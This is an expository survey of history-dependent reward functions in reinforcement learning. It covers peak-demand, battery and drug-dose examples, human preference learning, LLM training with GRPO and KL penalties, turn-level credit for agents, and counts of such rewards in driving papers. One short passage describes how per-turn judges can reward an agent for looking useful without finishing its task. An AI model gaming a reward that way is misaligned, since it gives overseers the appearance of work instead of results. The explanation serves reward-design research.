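Tasks whose steps must follow a fixed order can need little or no memory. Suppose a shutdown has four steps, and each leaves a visible result, such as a closed valve. The state then shows which steps are complete, so a per-step reward can penalize the third step if the second isn't done yet. Memory is needed if a step, such as a phone call to the control room, leaves no trace. It is also needed if the reward arrives only at the end, because all 24 possible orders lead to the same final state. In that case, one extra bit that records whether any step was out of order is enough.

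Medication can require a running total, because some drugs cause lasting harm after a certain lifetime dose, whatever the timing. If the limit is 1,000 units and a dose takes the total from 900 to 1,050, the penalty at that step can be based on the 50 units above the limit. For drugs that the body clears, the relevant quantity is usually the amount still present, which can fall, unlike a lifetime total. If a patient takes 100 units a day and the body removes 20% between doses, the level right after each dose goes from 100 to 180 to 244, and eventually approaches 500. In both cases, one number is enough to summarize the past doses.

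In the care-robot example from Thiébaux and colleagues, the robot also has to remember whether the patient has taken a pill in the current eight-hour period, because it gets a penalty if it fails to prevent a second one.

The following table compares these goals. The memory column assumes that the state otherwise describes only the present situation.

| Kind of goal | Memory needed | Usual handling | Level of deployment |
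|---|---|---|---|
| Peak demand charge | Highest load in the billing period | Charge only for increases | Tested on recorded building data |
| Drawdown | Highest value and largest drop so far | Penalize only increases in the largest drop | Worked example only |
| Battery wear | Turning points of all unfinished cycles | Keep one to three turning points, or charge an average cost per unit of energy | Simulation, partly with real market data |
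| Video bitrate limit | Bits used and error so far | Give running totals as inputs and score the whole clip | In use at YouTube |
| Advertising budget | Money and time left | Put both in the state, or change the weights by hand as the deadline approaches | In use at Alibaba and Pinterest |
| Repeated advertisements and messages | Time since each item, or a weighted count of recent messages | Counters or a penalty for frequent messages | Clinical trials and commercial apps |
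| Patrolling | One timer per place | Put the timers in the state | Illustration only |
| Ordered procedure | Position in the sequence, if completed steps leave no trace | Reward machine or a few flags | Illustration only |
| Cumulative drug dose | Lifetime total or amount still in the body | Put the amount in the state | Illustration only |

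## What changes when a whole episode is scored at once, as in training language models?

An engineer who charges for peak demand or penalizes jerky commands can write down the formula and see which past information it depends on. For many other goals, nobody has a formula, so a person watches a robot or reads an answer and gives one verdict on the whole of it. That verdict may depend on anything that happened in the episode, but the reward is history-dependent only if the verdict depends on something the state leaves out. Robots and language models differ sharply in whether the state leaves out such information.

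### Learning a reward from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play video games and control simulated robots without showing them the usual reward. People watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better clip. A neural network then learned a reward r(o, a) for each observation o and action a. If the rewards in two clips add up to G₁ and G₂, the model predicts that a person will prefer the first clip with probability

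exp(G₁) / (exp(G₁) + exp(G₂))

With totals of 3 and 2, for example, the predicted probability that a person chooses the option with the higher total is 73%. Training adjusts the rewards to fit these predictions to people's choices as well as possible, while the agent learns to maximize the predicted reward. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

Adding up the rewards treats each moment as having a value of its own, whatever came before it, and gives every moment the same weight. Two clips with the same observations and actions in a different order therefore get the same score. Christiano and colleagues point out that a recurrent network could instead compute the reward from the whole sequence of observations. For the video games, they let the reward depend on the last four observations.

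The length of the clips also limits which rewards a network can learn. Nobody can tell from two seconds of video whether somebody ordered coffee a minute earlier, so a network can't learn the coffee robot's reward from comparisons of such clips, however much memory it has.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that most work in the area assumes a per-step reward, and it names only a few exceptions.

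### Learning the memory along with the reward

One of the exceptions is Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*. They give each recorded episode a single label, its return, and leave the individual steps unlabeled. This resembles a problem called multiple instance learning, in which a label belongs to a bag of items and a program has to work out what each item contributed. In their version, the steps in the bag have an order, and earlier steps can affect the value of later ones through a hidden state h:

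hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

reward at step t = R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁)

An LSTM learns the update rule δ and the reward R by fitting the sum of each episode's rewards to that episode's label. The agent then receives h along with the ordinary state. This is state augmentation, but nobody has to design the pending bit by hand.

Early and colleagues tested this on five tasks. In the first four, the state contains only the agent's position on a plane.

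- *Timer.* A treasure zone costs 1 point per step for the first 50 steps and pays 1 point per step afterwards.
- *Moving.* The treasure zone slides from side to side.
- *Key.* The treasure pays only if the agent has already visited another zone to collect a key.
- *Charger.* The treasure pays more the longer the agent has spent in a charging zone.
- *Lunar Lander.* A spacecraft must land, stay on the pad for 50 steps, then take off again and hover.

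Two numbers of memory are enough for each task. On the key task, the average squared error in predicting an episode's return was 7.76 for a per-step model and 0.39 for the LSTM design that did best overall. Agents trained with that design did nearly as well as agents given the true reward and the true memory, and did better than them on Timer and Lunar Lander. Agents given the true reward but no memory did poorly. The LSTM design mattered a good deal, since the lander reliably learned to hover with only one of the three.

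The labels came from a program whose reward was designed to require memory. The experiments therefore show that an agent can learn the missing memory from whole-episode scores, but they do not show whether people's judgments require it.

### Do people's judgments depend on earlier events?

In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) used real comparisons that they made themselves. Their model lets the reward at each step depend on everything earlier in the clip and weights each step by its apparent importance. They compared it with a per-step reward and with an LSTM that uses history but weights all steps equally. The table shows the scores of agents trained on each reward, on scales where 100 means expert performance or success in every attempt.

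| Reward used for training | Mazes | Walking and hopping | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step, learned | 20.2 | 62.4 | 72.8 |
| LSTM, learned | 24.3 | 71.0 | 68.7 |
| Preference Transformer, learned | 49.4 | 83.7 | 74.7 |
| The benchmark's own reward | 58.8 | 84.4 | 78.6 |

This is some evidence that human judgments depend on history, but it isn't conclusive. Preference Transformer also did well when a program made the comparisons by adding up a per-step reward that doesn't depend on history. Kim and colleagues suggest that the reward the model produces is easier to learn from. The agents in the table were also memoryless, so they could act on the past only as far as the current state revealed it.

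The per-step model may also have been poorly tuned. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) retrained a per-step model on the same human comparisons with more careful settings, and added training data by cutting random sections out of the clips. The per-step reward's average score over the eight walking, hopping and arm tasks rose from 67.6 to 83.7, against 79.2 for Preference Transformer. Scores varied widely between runs, so this doesn't show that the per-step reward is better, but most of the apparent advantage of history disappeared. The retest left out the mazes, where the gap had been largest.

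The double backflip is a better example of real history-dependence. Kim and colleagues used 300 comparisons to teach a one-legged robot to rotate twice in each jump. The reward has to depend on how many times the robot has rotated, and an agent with a per-step reward failed to learn the trick.

People's preferences can also differ from summed reward without depending on history. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes one clip of a car speeding toward a brick wall and another of a car escaping a crash with a scrape. Only the second car has lost any reward so far, yet most people would probably prefer the second clip. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge clips by *regret*, meaning how far each action falls short of the best available one. They collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people who had learned to play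 a delivery game, and regret predicted the choices better than summed reward did (a loss of 0.57 against 0.62, where guessing gives 0.69).

Regret is a sum of terms that each depend only on a state and an action, so it doesn't depend on history. Each term takes into account what is likely to happen next. A judgment can therefore be independent of history even when summed reward predicts it badly. The way people judge may also not be fixed. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies how to get people to follow a chosen rule, such as summed reward or regret.

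Live feedback is similarly hard to interpret. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), people scored agents while watching them play simple games, and nearly identical situations at least 100 steps apart received very different scores. The paper takes this as strong evidence that human feedback is inconsistent, but the same pattern would appear if people judged each moment in light of earlier ones, or if they were getting bored. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) assumes, plausibly, that people step in to correct a robot once its small deviations have added up. If so, each correction depends on a running total.

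A cleaner test would show people the same event after different, randomly chosen beginnings. Two studies of robot failures come close to this. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people solved puzzles with a robot that sometimes froze, misplaced a piece or failed to pick one up. People's trust after a failure depended on the kind of failure before it and on how the robot had reacted to that earlier failure. Whether the failures were all of the same kind made little difference.

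In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 326 people watch videos of a robot and bet on whether it would succeed next time. A failure followed immediately by a success affected the bets about as much as a success alone. But each group had around 30 people, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. On a scale from −5 to 5, confidence rose by 0.23 after a fumble followed by a success and by 1.31 after a success alone, each with a standard error of about 0.7.

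Both studies measured people's opinions of the robot, which should sensibly depend on its past behavior. Asking people to rate its latest action might give a different result. *PrefMoE* (2026) therefore goes beyond this evidence when it states that human preferences are often non-Markovian.

### Scoring a finished answer

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, describes the usual formulation, in which the state is the prompt plus all the text so far and the action is the next token. Because the state is the complete history of the episode, any score for the finished answer is an ordinary per-step reward that is 0 for every token except the last, which gets the score.

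When the state includes all the text so far, there are too many possible states to store a separate value for each. A language model doesn't need to, because it already reads all the text to choose the next token and can treat similar texts similarly.

Suppose a model answers an arithmetic question in 120 tokens. A program awards 1 point if the final number is right. The designer also subtracts 0.002 for each token beyond 100, and 0.1 for each sentence that repeats an earlier one. The answer is correct and repeats itself once, so its score is

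1 − 20 × 0.002 − 0.1 = 0.86

The designer can give the whole 0.86 at the end, or she can subtract 0.002 at each of the last 20 tokens, subtract 0.1 at the token that completes the repeated sentence, and give 1 at the end. Without discounting, the total is the same. Both versions are per-step rewards because the state contains all the text so far, and therefore its length and any repeated sentences. They would not be per-step if the state contained only part of the text.

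| Part of the score | Memory needed if the state is only the latest token | Memory needed if the state is the prompt and all text so far |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final number | The question and the number written so far | None |
| Length penalty | A token counter | None |
| Repetition penalty | A growing record of earlier sentences | None |
| Readers' overall preference | Possibly the whole text | None |

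Discounting would itself penalize longer answers. With γ = 0.99 per token, a reward of 1 at the end of a 120-token answer is worth about 0.3 at the start.

When no program can check the answer, designers often use a *reward model*, a network that learns from people's comparisons of answers. It can use the same formula as for the robot clips, but with one number per answer. As Knox and colleagues point out, the best-known language-model systems treat an answer as a clip with a single step. Nothing has to be added up, so a sentence's value can depend on the rest of the answer, as when a punch line is good because of the set-up three sentences earlier.

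### The same credit for every token

If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, the rewards from any token onward add up to the final score. The policy-gradient formula for whole returns therefore multiplies every token's term by the same number. This is exact, and it doesn't require working out which tokens deserved the reward. The drawback is noise, because a pointless remark in a correct answer gets as much credit as the decisive step. This averages out over many answers, since pointless remarks appear in wrong answers too.

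GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, reduces the noise by comparing answers to the same prompt. Suppose it samples four answers and one is correct. The average score is 0.25, so every token in the correct answer gets a credit of 0.75 and every token in the others gets −0.25. According to Zhang, giving every token in an answer the same credit is crude but workable for shorter texts, but R1's answers to hard competition problems average about 23,000 tokens.

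Subtracting the group's average leaves the goal unchanged, since it shifts the scores of all answers to a prompt by the same amount. GRPO normally also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which does change the goal. If a model solves a problem with probability p and the groups are large, the division multiplies the gradient for that problem by 1/√(p(1 − p)). A small increase in p then counts 2.3 times as much at p = 0.05 as at p = 0.5. In effect, the algorithm maximizes the average of 2 arcsin(√p) over the problems instead of the average of p. No fixed score for single answers has this effect, so the training goal is a mild form of policy-level objective.

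Language model training also commonly includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this training. In the standard objective in *TRACE* (2026), a paper on training tool-using agents, the penalty is a weight β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Suppose two answers are equally good and the reference model gives each of them half the time. The penalty is β ln 2, or about 0.69β, if the model always gives the same answer, and zero if it chooses between them with equal probability. As with the museum guard, no fixed score for each answer can favor the even mixture.

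This penalty is easy to handle because a program can compute it token by token from the model's current probabilities. Designers tend to use it as a safeguard during training, not because they care about the old probabilities. But it means much of language-model training isn't pure reward maximization, even when the reward is per-step.

### When the text no longer contains everything

Language models increasingly work as agents that run programs, search the web and use other tools over many turns. Zhang cites one setup for fixing software bugs in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, or roughly 2,000 tokens per turn. A model with room for 32,000 tokens would see only the last 16 turns or so, so the software around it has to cut or summarize the rest.

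Suppose the user's first message said not to change a program's public interface, and a grader who can see the full log later checks whether the agent obeyed. Once that message is no longer in the agent's context, a run with this request can look identical to the agent to one without it. The reward is therefore history-dependent relative to the text the agent can see. The remedy is again state augmentation, such as always keeping a list of the user's conditions in context.

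A summary serves the same purpose if it keeps the right information. When the agent writes its own summaries, writing them is an action that the final score can train. But this is difficult because a bad summary may cause problems dozens of turns later. Memory-R2, a method in Zhang's survey, deals with this by comparing runs that start from the same memory contents.

When an agent uses tools, it may not see everything its reward depends on. An agent that works with a database, for example, sees only the results of its queries. If it knows the starting contents and nobody else makes changes, it can work out the current contents from its own log. If other people are changing the same records, the log gives only evidence about what they contain, as with an opponent's cards in poker. A reward for leaving exactly one refund on a customer's account is per-step if the state includes the database,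 but part of that state is hidden from the agent.

Hidden state can also make it impossible to tell from logs whether an action helped. Zhang proves this with a small construction. Suppose an agent used search tool A in half of its runs and tool B in the other half, and succeeded every time. A might always work, while B works only under the hidden conditions in which the agent chose it. Using A everywhere would then succeed twice as often as using B everywhere. But the reverse could also be true and the logs would be the same, so no algorithm can distinguish the two cases from the logs alone. Distinguishing them requires restoring the hidden conditions and trying the other tool.

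When one conversation affects later ones, the designer has to decide where an episode ends. Some of these effects only require memory. For example, a tutor that shouldn't repeat yesterday's exercise needs a record of it. But suppose that giving a student the solution earns a rating of 0.9 today and leads to 0.3 in the next lesson, while explaining the method earns 0.7 and then 0.8. Training on each conversation separately favors giving the solution, although explaining has the higher total (1.5 against 1.2). More memory wouldn't fix this, so the designer has to extend the episode to cover both lessons or add an estimate of the later effect to today's score.

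A limit on an average, such as refusing at most 1% of harmless requests, is a policy-level objective.

### Scores that compare several answers

Sometimes a user can draw several answers and keep the best one, as when a program tests each candidate solution. The natural goal is then for at least one of k answers to be correct. Suppose answer A to an ambiguous question is right for 60% of the people who ask it, answer B is right for the other 40%, and the model samples two answers independently.

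| Policy | Chance that one answer is right | Chance that at least one of two is right |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Always B | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| A with probability 0.6, otherwise B | 0.52 | 0.76 |

The mixed policy is worse than always answering A for a single attempt, but it is the best possible policy for two independent attempts. Success in at least one of k independent attempts is therefore also a policy-level objective.

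The objective becomes an ordinary reward if the model writes both answers in one response, because the score then depends only on the text of that response. The model can write A followed by B and be right every time. Whether this task needs a history-dependent reward therefore depends as much on how the episode is defined as on how the state is defined.

The two goals can also rank models differently when every problem has one clear answer. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest scores 0.5 with one attempt or four. A model that solves each problem 40% of the time scores 0.4 with one attempt but 1 − 0.6⁴ = 0.87 with four.

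An algorithm can train a model to solve a problem at least once in k attempts by scaling the usual reward. If p is the chance of solving the problem in one attempt, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and its gradient is k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ times the gradient of p. For k = 4, this factor is 2.9 at p = 0.1, 0.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.004 at p = 0.9, so training concentrates on problems the model usually fails. The factor changes as the model improves, like the temporary rewards for the museum guard.

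Diversity works the same way. A designer who wants ten separately sampled stories to differ from each other can't judge that from a single story. But if the request is for one list of ten different names, any repeats are visible in the list, so a per-step reward is enough.

Sometimes no set of scores can match people's comparisons between answers. Suppose three raters rank three answers as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Giving each answer a fixed score can't reproduce this cycle, even if the score depends on the answer's full text. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) treats such cycles as common when a system combines several people's preferences, and it trains on the preferences directly instead of fitting a reward model. An algorithm can still reward an answer for beating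 the model's other answers, but that reward depends on what else the model tends to write.

### Credit for single turns

If an agent fails after 60 turns because of one mistake at turn 3, a single score for the whole run penalizes the good turns as much as the bad one. If the agent can see its full log, the score still counts as a per-step reward, and the only problem is how long the agent takes to learn from it. Zhang reports that in the RAGEN study, agents trained this way ended up repeating the same safe actions.

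For an agent fixing a bug, for example, one solution is to estimate the chance of success after each turn and credit that turn with the change in the estimate, much as RUDDER does.

| Turn | Estimated chance of success afterwards | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | – |
| Finds the faulty file | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| Runs an irrelevant search | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Edits the file | 0.9 | +0.5 |
| Runs the tests, which pass | 1.0 | +0.1 |

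The credits add up to 0.8, the final result minus the starting estimate. Every successful run from this starting point has the same total, so the breakdown doesn't change which runs are best. SPA-RL uses differences like these, and IGPO uses differences between log probabilities.

Other methods compare a turn with alternatives. GiGPO compares steps taken from the same situation in different runs and gives more credit to those that led to better results. Exact matches can be rare, and a step without one can't be compared, so *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) also gives weight to similar situations. It was tested only on fairly small models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. *TreeHCA* (2026) scores a turn by the successes and failures among the continuations that branch from it.

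A learned critic can also estimate the value of each turn. SWEET-RL gives its critic information that the agent doesn't have, such as the correct answer. *VETTA* (2026) estimates separate values for turns and for tokens, so that it credits a good turn as a whole and gives more credit to the tokens that mattered most within it.

Some of the reported gains are large. According to Zhang, training AgentPRM's critic took an eighth of the data needed to estimate each step's value by repeatedly continuing the episode from that step. TARL, which has a language model judge every turn, raised the pass rate on a test of tool use by more than 6%. CARL updated the model only on the turns where it was most uncertain, and matched full training with 72% fewer updates. Each paper used its own baselines, tasks and models, so these figures don't show which method is best.

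Scoring each turn with a judge can reward an agent more for looking useful than for finishing the task. Suppose a judge gives 0.1 for every turn that looks useful, and finishing the task adds 1. An agent that finishes in five useful turns gets 1.5, while one that takes 20 useful-looking turns and never finishes gets 2. If the judge instead estimates progress toward the goal and the agent's reward is only the change in that estimate, looking useful adds nothing to the total, provided that the actual result replaces the last estimate.

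## How common are history-dependent rewards in practice?

The same reward can be history-dependent under one state description and per-step under another, so a figure such as "30% of rewards depend on history" means little without a specified state description. Several papers still make general claims about how common these rewards are.

### Claims without counts

Rens and colleagues say it can be argued that, in practice, "non-Markovian tasks are more the norm than Markovian ones". Gaon and Brafman write, more cautiously, that "many real-world rewards are non-Markovian". Neither paper cites a count of tasks to support its claim.

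Rens and colleagues give three reasons for taking history-dependent rewards seriously. The first is that people often describe a task as a series of milestones, each with its own reward. That is true, but milestones that leave visible traces, like the closed valves in a reactor shutdown, may need no memory. The second is that state descriptions may leave out relevant features. Whether a task needs a history-dependent reward then depends as much on the engineer's choice of state as on the task. The third is that finite-state machines help to track good and bad situations. This is a reason to use the machines, but it doesn't show how often a task requires one.

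Gaon and Brafman cite work by Michael Littman and others on robots whose designers state goals in a high-level language. That work shows that people want to express goals about order and timing, but not what share of their goals are of this kind. The experiments of Abel and colleagues can't show this share either, because they used random tasks rather than tasks people wanted done.

Shi (2025), in *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that most statistical methods for planning a patient's treatment let rewards and transitions depend on the patient's entire history, while machine-learning researchers more often assume an MDP. Because the choice of model depends partly on the researcher's field, the popularity of either model is weak evidence about how many tasks need history.

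### Three different counts

How common history-dependent rewards are depends on which of at least three definitions is used. A reward can count as history-dependent if it uses something outside the physical state, such as the previous motor command, or if it uses something the deployed policy doesn't receive. A third definition counts only goals that can't be expressed as a per-step reward, whatever fixed-size memory the designer adds. A single system can meet one definition but not another.

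| Example | Outside the physical state? | Missing from the policy's inputs? | Beyond any fixed-size memory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with an action-rate penalty that receives its last action | Yes | No | No |
| Robot rewarded for time in the air that receives no foot timers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Car rewarded for a target speed computed from data it lacks on the road | No | Yes | No |
| Robot limited to half a unit of energy per step on average | No | No | Yes |

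By the first count, history-dependent rewards are probably the norm in legged robotics. Many projects start from standard training tasks for walking robots, which combine an action-rate penalty with a reward for the time the feet spend in the air. The second count can be lower, because engineers often supply the missing information, or higher, because it includes hidden facts unrelated to the past.

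The third count should be close to zero for rewards that a program calculates during episodes with a time limit. The program runs on a computer with finite memory, so some finite summary of the past must be enough to calculate the reward. The remaining cases are mostly policy-level objectives, such as limits on averages. These aren't rare, since the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model puts much of language-model training in this group, even though the score for each answer is per-step.

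The answer also depends on what one counts. A count of papers gives a simulated battery the same weight as a chatbot. If the count were weighted by use, language models would dominate, and most scores would be per-step.

### Ten reward functions for driving

The most useful set of published rewards comes from *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, in which Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) looked for mistakes in the rewards of 19 papers on self-driving cars. They included every such paper they had found at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and wrote out ten of the reward functions in full. Since they didn't choose papers based on whether the rewards used history, these ten are a fairer test than examples from papers about history-dependent rewards.

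In the next table, the state includes the positions and speeds of all vehicles, the road, the traffic lights, the planned route and any current navigation command. The reward can also use the action and the next state.

| Task | What the reward scores | What it needs from earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| Driving through a crowd | Time, acceleration, collisions | Nothing |
| Driving through a roundabout | Speed, steering angle, collisions, leaving the lane, time | Nothing |
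| City driving, scored by changes | Changes in distance, speed, damage and overlap with the sidewalk or other lane | Nothing |
| Keeping a desired speed in traffic | Speed, lane changes | Nothing |
| Crossing an intersection | Time, collisions, reaching the other side | Nothing |
| Racing in a video game | Speed along the track, heading, distance from the center | Nothing |
| City driving with navigation commands | Steering, speed, collisions, sidewalk, opposite lane | Nothing |
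| Highway driving | Speed, overtaking, lane changes, collisions | Nothing |
| City driving with a motion planner | Arrival, collisions, running out of time, red lights, lane, target speed, distance covered, distance from obstacles | A clock and the current target speed |
| City driving along a computed path | Desired speed, position, heading, ending in failure | Nothing |

Only one of the ten systems needs earlier information to compute its reward. In that system, the agent raises or lowers a target speed by a fixed percentage, and the reward depends on how closely the car follows that target. Two cars could be at the same place and moving at 10 meters per second, but one could have a target of 10 and the other a target of 12 because their agents made different choices earlier. The reward also includes a penalty of 50 for running out of time, so it depends on the elapsed time as well. Adding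 the target speed and the elapsed time to the state is enough to make the reward per-step.

Six of the ten systems limit the length of an episode, but only this one penalizes the car for reaching the limit. In the other five, a clock can end the episode without affecting the reward. Knox and colleagues suspect that most of the limits exist only to keep training manageable.

Two other rewards, one for changes in distance and speed and one for overtaking, compare the situation before and after a step. They count as per-step only because the definition includes the next state.

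The last reward in the table shows how the second count can differ from the first. Its desired speed depends on traffic lights and obstacles, which the training program reads directly from the simulator. Knox and colleagues note that the agent doesn't have the information needed to compute the reward during testing. The missing information is about the present, so a longer memory helps only if earlier camera images reveal it.

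One case in ten is a very rough figure. Even if the ten papers were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The papers also cover just one field, and Knox and colleagues chose them arbitrarily from the 19.

A larger count would take a lot of work. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode, so Knox and colleagues had to ask the other nine papers' authors for the missing details. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found that work on autonomous driving puts too little emphasis on designing the reward.

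Driving also has a goal that belongs in the third count. California requires companies to report how many miles their cars drive per disengagement, which is when the automation switches off or a safety driver takes over. No fixed penalty per disengagement ranks all policies the way this ratio does. A policy that averages 100 miles and one disengagement per week ties with one that averages 300 miles and three, so the penalty would have to be worth 100 miles. But 200 miles with one disengagement also ties with 400 miles with two, which would require a penalty of 200 miles. Letting the reward depend on more of each drive's history doesn't help, because the ratio is calculated from averages over many drives.

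### What statistical tests detect

Researchers can also test recorded data for dependence on the past. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, describe a test that uses two models. One predicts the next observation from the current observation and action, and the other predicts the previous observation and action from the current ones. If the current step contains everything relevant, the two models' errors should be unrelated. A correlation suggests that the past contains information about the future that the current step lacks. This reasoning holds even if one of the models is wrong.

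Shi applied this test and a newer one to eight weeks of data from six people with type 1 diabetes. Each hourly observation contained the person's average blood glucose, calories eaten and exercise, and the action was the insulin dose. Both tests rejected the hypothesis that one, two or three hours of data were enough, but neither rejected it for four to ten hours. A policy learned from four-hour windows had an estimated return of −52.57, compared with −90.82 for one-hour windows.

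The large improvement from a one-hour window to a four-hour window suggests that the extra data helped, but four hours may not be exactly the right length. The estimated returns fluctuated for longer windows, with −54.85 for eight hours and −65.08 for nine. The data came from only six people, so such differences could easily be due to chance.

More importantly, this is evidence about transitions. The reward depended only on whether blood glucose was in the normal range, which a single observation shows. The earlier hours presumably mattered because food and insulin act slowly. To simplify the test, Shi and colleagues assume that the current state, the action and the next state determine the reward. They note that this is always true if the state includes the reward. A history-dependent reward could then cause a rejection, but so could history-dependent transitions, and the test couldn't distinguish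 the two.

A newer method gives a score instead of a yes-or-no answer. Mysore (2026), in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, first trains a model to predict the next observation from the current observation and action. It then checks whether two earlier steps help to predict the errors that remain:

score = (error without history − error with history) / error without history

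If history reduces the squared error from 0.50 to 0.40, the score is 0.2. Negative scores count as zero.

Mysore tested this on six standard benchmarks, from balancing a pole to simulated running robots, by adding noise that was correlated from one step to the next. In seven of the 16 combinations of benchmark and learning algorithm, the score rose significantly as the correlation grew. In eight, it fell, because the first model had already captured much of the pattern. A low score is therefore poor evidence that history doesn't matter. When the noise had no correlation over time, the scores were close to zero, so the benchmarks showed little sign of needing history without the added correlation.

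This is unsurprising for tasks such as keeping a pole upright or running forward, where the current step shows how well the agent is doing. Results on these benchmarks provide little evidence about tasks such as limiting peak demand or sending occasional reminders.

The same approach could test rewards directly. The first model would predict the reward from the state, action and next state, and the second would be used to check whether earlier steps improve the prediction. This would be most useful for human ratings, because when a designer has written the reward as a formula, reading the formula is easier.

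### Memory in working robots

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024) surveys systems that have worked outside simulation, using a six-level scale that runs from simulation only to commercial products. It classifies rewards as sparse or dense, according to how often they are informative, but not by whether they depend on history. The two distinctions are independent, because a sparse reward, such as the one for checkmate, can be per-step, and a dense one, such as an action-rate penalty, can depend on history.

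In the survey's tables, 11 of 41 papers on locomotion, 8 of 30 on navigation and 8 of 41 on manipulation used a recurrent network or a transformer. These figures may understate the use of memory, since a simpler network can also receive a stack of past observations, or overstate it, since robots sometimes use transformers to combine camera images with other inputs.

An agent's use of memory is a poor indicator that its reward depends on history. Tang and colleagues explain that walking robots often receive a long history of observations because they can't directly sense the terrain or their contact with the ground. Such a robot would need memory even if its reward were only its current speed. And of the legged robots compared earlier, five out of six lacked some of the past information used in their rewards.

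The survey also suggests that the tasks robots can already do may be unrepresentative. The vast majority of the successes it covers are short tasks, such as walking at a given speed or rotating an object in the hand. Household jobs with many steps, where the order of steps and earlier requests seem most likely to matter, were still largely unsolved in 2024. If robots learn to do these jobs, history-dependent rewards could become more common, unless designers make all the relevant facts visible.

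Walking robots are also among the most mature applications of reinforcement learning. Tang and colleagues report that ANYbotics, Swiss-Mile and Boston Dynamics have built it into their four-legged robots. Judging from published research, some of these companies probably use smoothness penalties too, but we can't tell which rewards they chose just from the fact that they use reinforcement learning.

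### A tally of systems that use history

The next table lists 14 systems discussed earlier whose rewards use past information. It can show how often designers supply the memory such a reward needs, but not how common these rewards are, because every system was included as an example of one.

| System | What the reward needs from the past | Does the policy receive it? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six legged robots | Last one or two actions, often with foot timers or average torques | All of it in one system, part in five | From simulation to outdoor courses |
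| Racing drone | Last command | Yes | Beat three human champions |
| Car following another car | Last acceleration | No | Simulation |
| Two trading agents | Last position or current holdings | Yes | Tests on past market data |
| Battery lowering peak demand | Highest load so far | Yes | Tests on recorded building data |
| Battery limiting its own wear | Last three turning points, in a simplified wear model | Yes | Simulation |
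| Video encoder | Totals for the clip and averages of earlier results | The totals | In use at YouTube |
| Toothbrushing app | Weighted count of recent messages | Yes | Clinical trial |

Seven of the 14 policies receive everything their reward needs, six receive part of it and one receives none. The gaps are mostly in robotics, where a robot's posture and speed provide clues about the missing information. In trading and peak-demand control, the number the reward needs directly determines what the next action costs, so leaving it out would be a more obvious mistake.

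Three other well-known applications have goals that don't seem to need history. One is fusion research, where agents control the magnets that hold a hot plasma in place. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023) describes giving such an agent both its current error and the error accumulated over time. If the plasma stays one millimeter from its target, the current error stays the same while the accumulated error grows, which helps the agent detect and correct the persistent offset. But a reward for closeness to the target can be calculated from the current error alone. Practical use of these agents was still limited in 2023.

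X's *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes how reinforcement learning took over the most complex navigation task for the stratospheric balloons of its Loon project. The controllers had to use the winds to keep balloons near a chosen place. The reward can be computed from a balloon's current position, although choosing a good action may require knowledge of earlier winds.

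The third application is cooling buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by a team from DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane, reports energy savings of about 9% and 13% in live experiments at two sites. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the objective was to use less energy within strict comfort and safety limits, and the agent returned control to the existing system when it had no safe action. A reward based on energy use needs no record of earlier steps, unlike one based on a monthly demand charge. The survey doesn't count the better-known cooling of Google's data centers as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the controller there may have used a different method.

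### Why do so many published rewards look per-step?

One explanation is that few of the tasks need a history-dependent reward. This fits plasma control, balloons, cooling, most of the driving rewards, and the short robot tasks in the survey by Tang and colleagues. However, researchers may have chosen the robot tasks, or succeeded at them, partly because they were simple.

Designers may also have put the relevant history into the state. If a paper lists "highest load this month" as a state variable, its reward can be an ordinary per-step one, and a reader who looks only at the reward formula would miss the history. Half of the systems in the tally fit this explanation. It probably accounts for many cases in energy and finance, where bills and account balances already contain the necessary history.

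The remaining explanation is that designers use a simpler reward in place of what they want. The driving papers are good evidence of this. Knox and colleagues found that at least 13 of the 19 rewards included hints about how to drive, such as staying near the center of the lane, as well as desired outcomes. Researchers behind eight of the papers described how they had designed their rewards, and all eight rewards had been adjusted by trial and error until the agent behaved acceptably.

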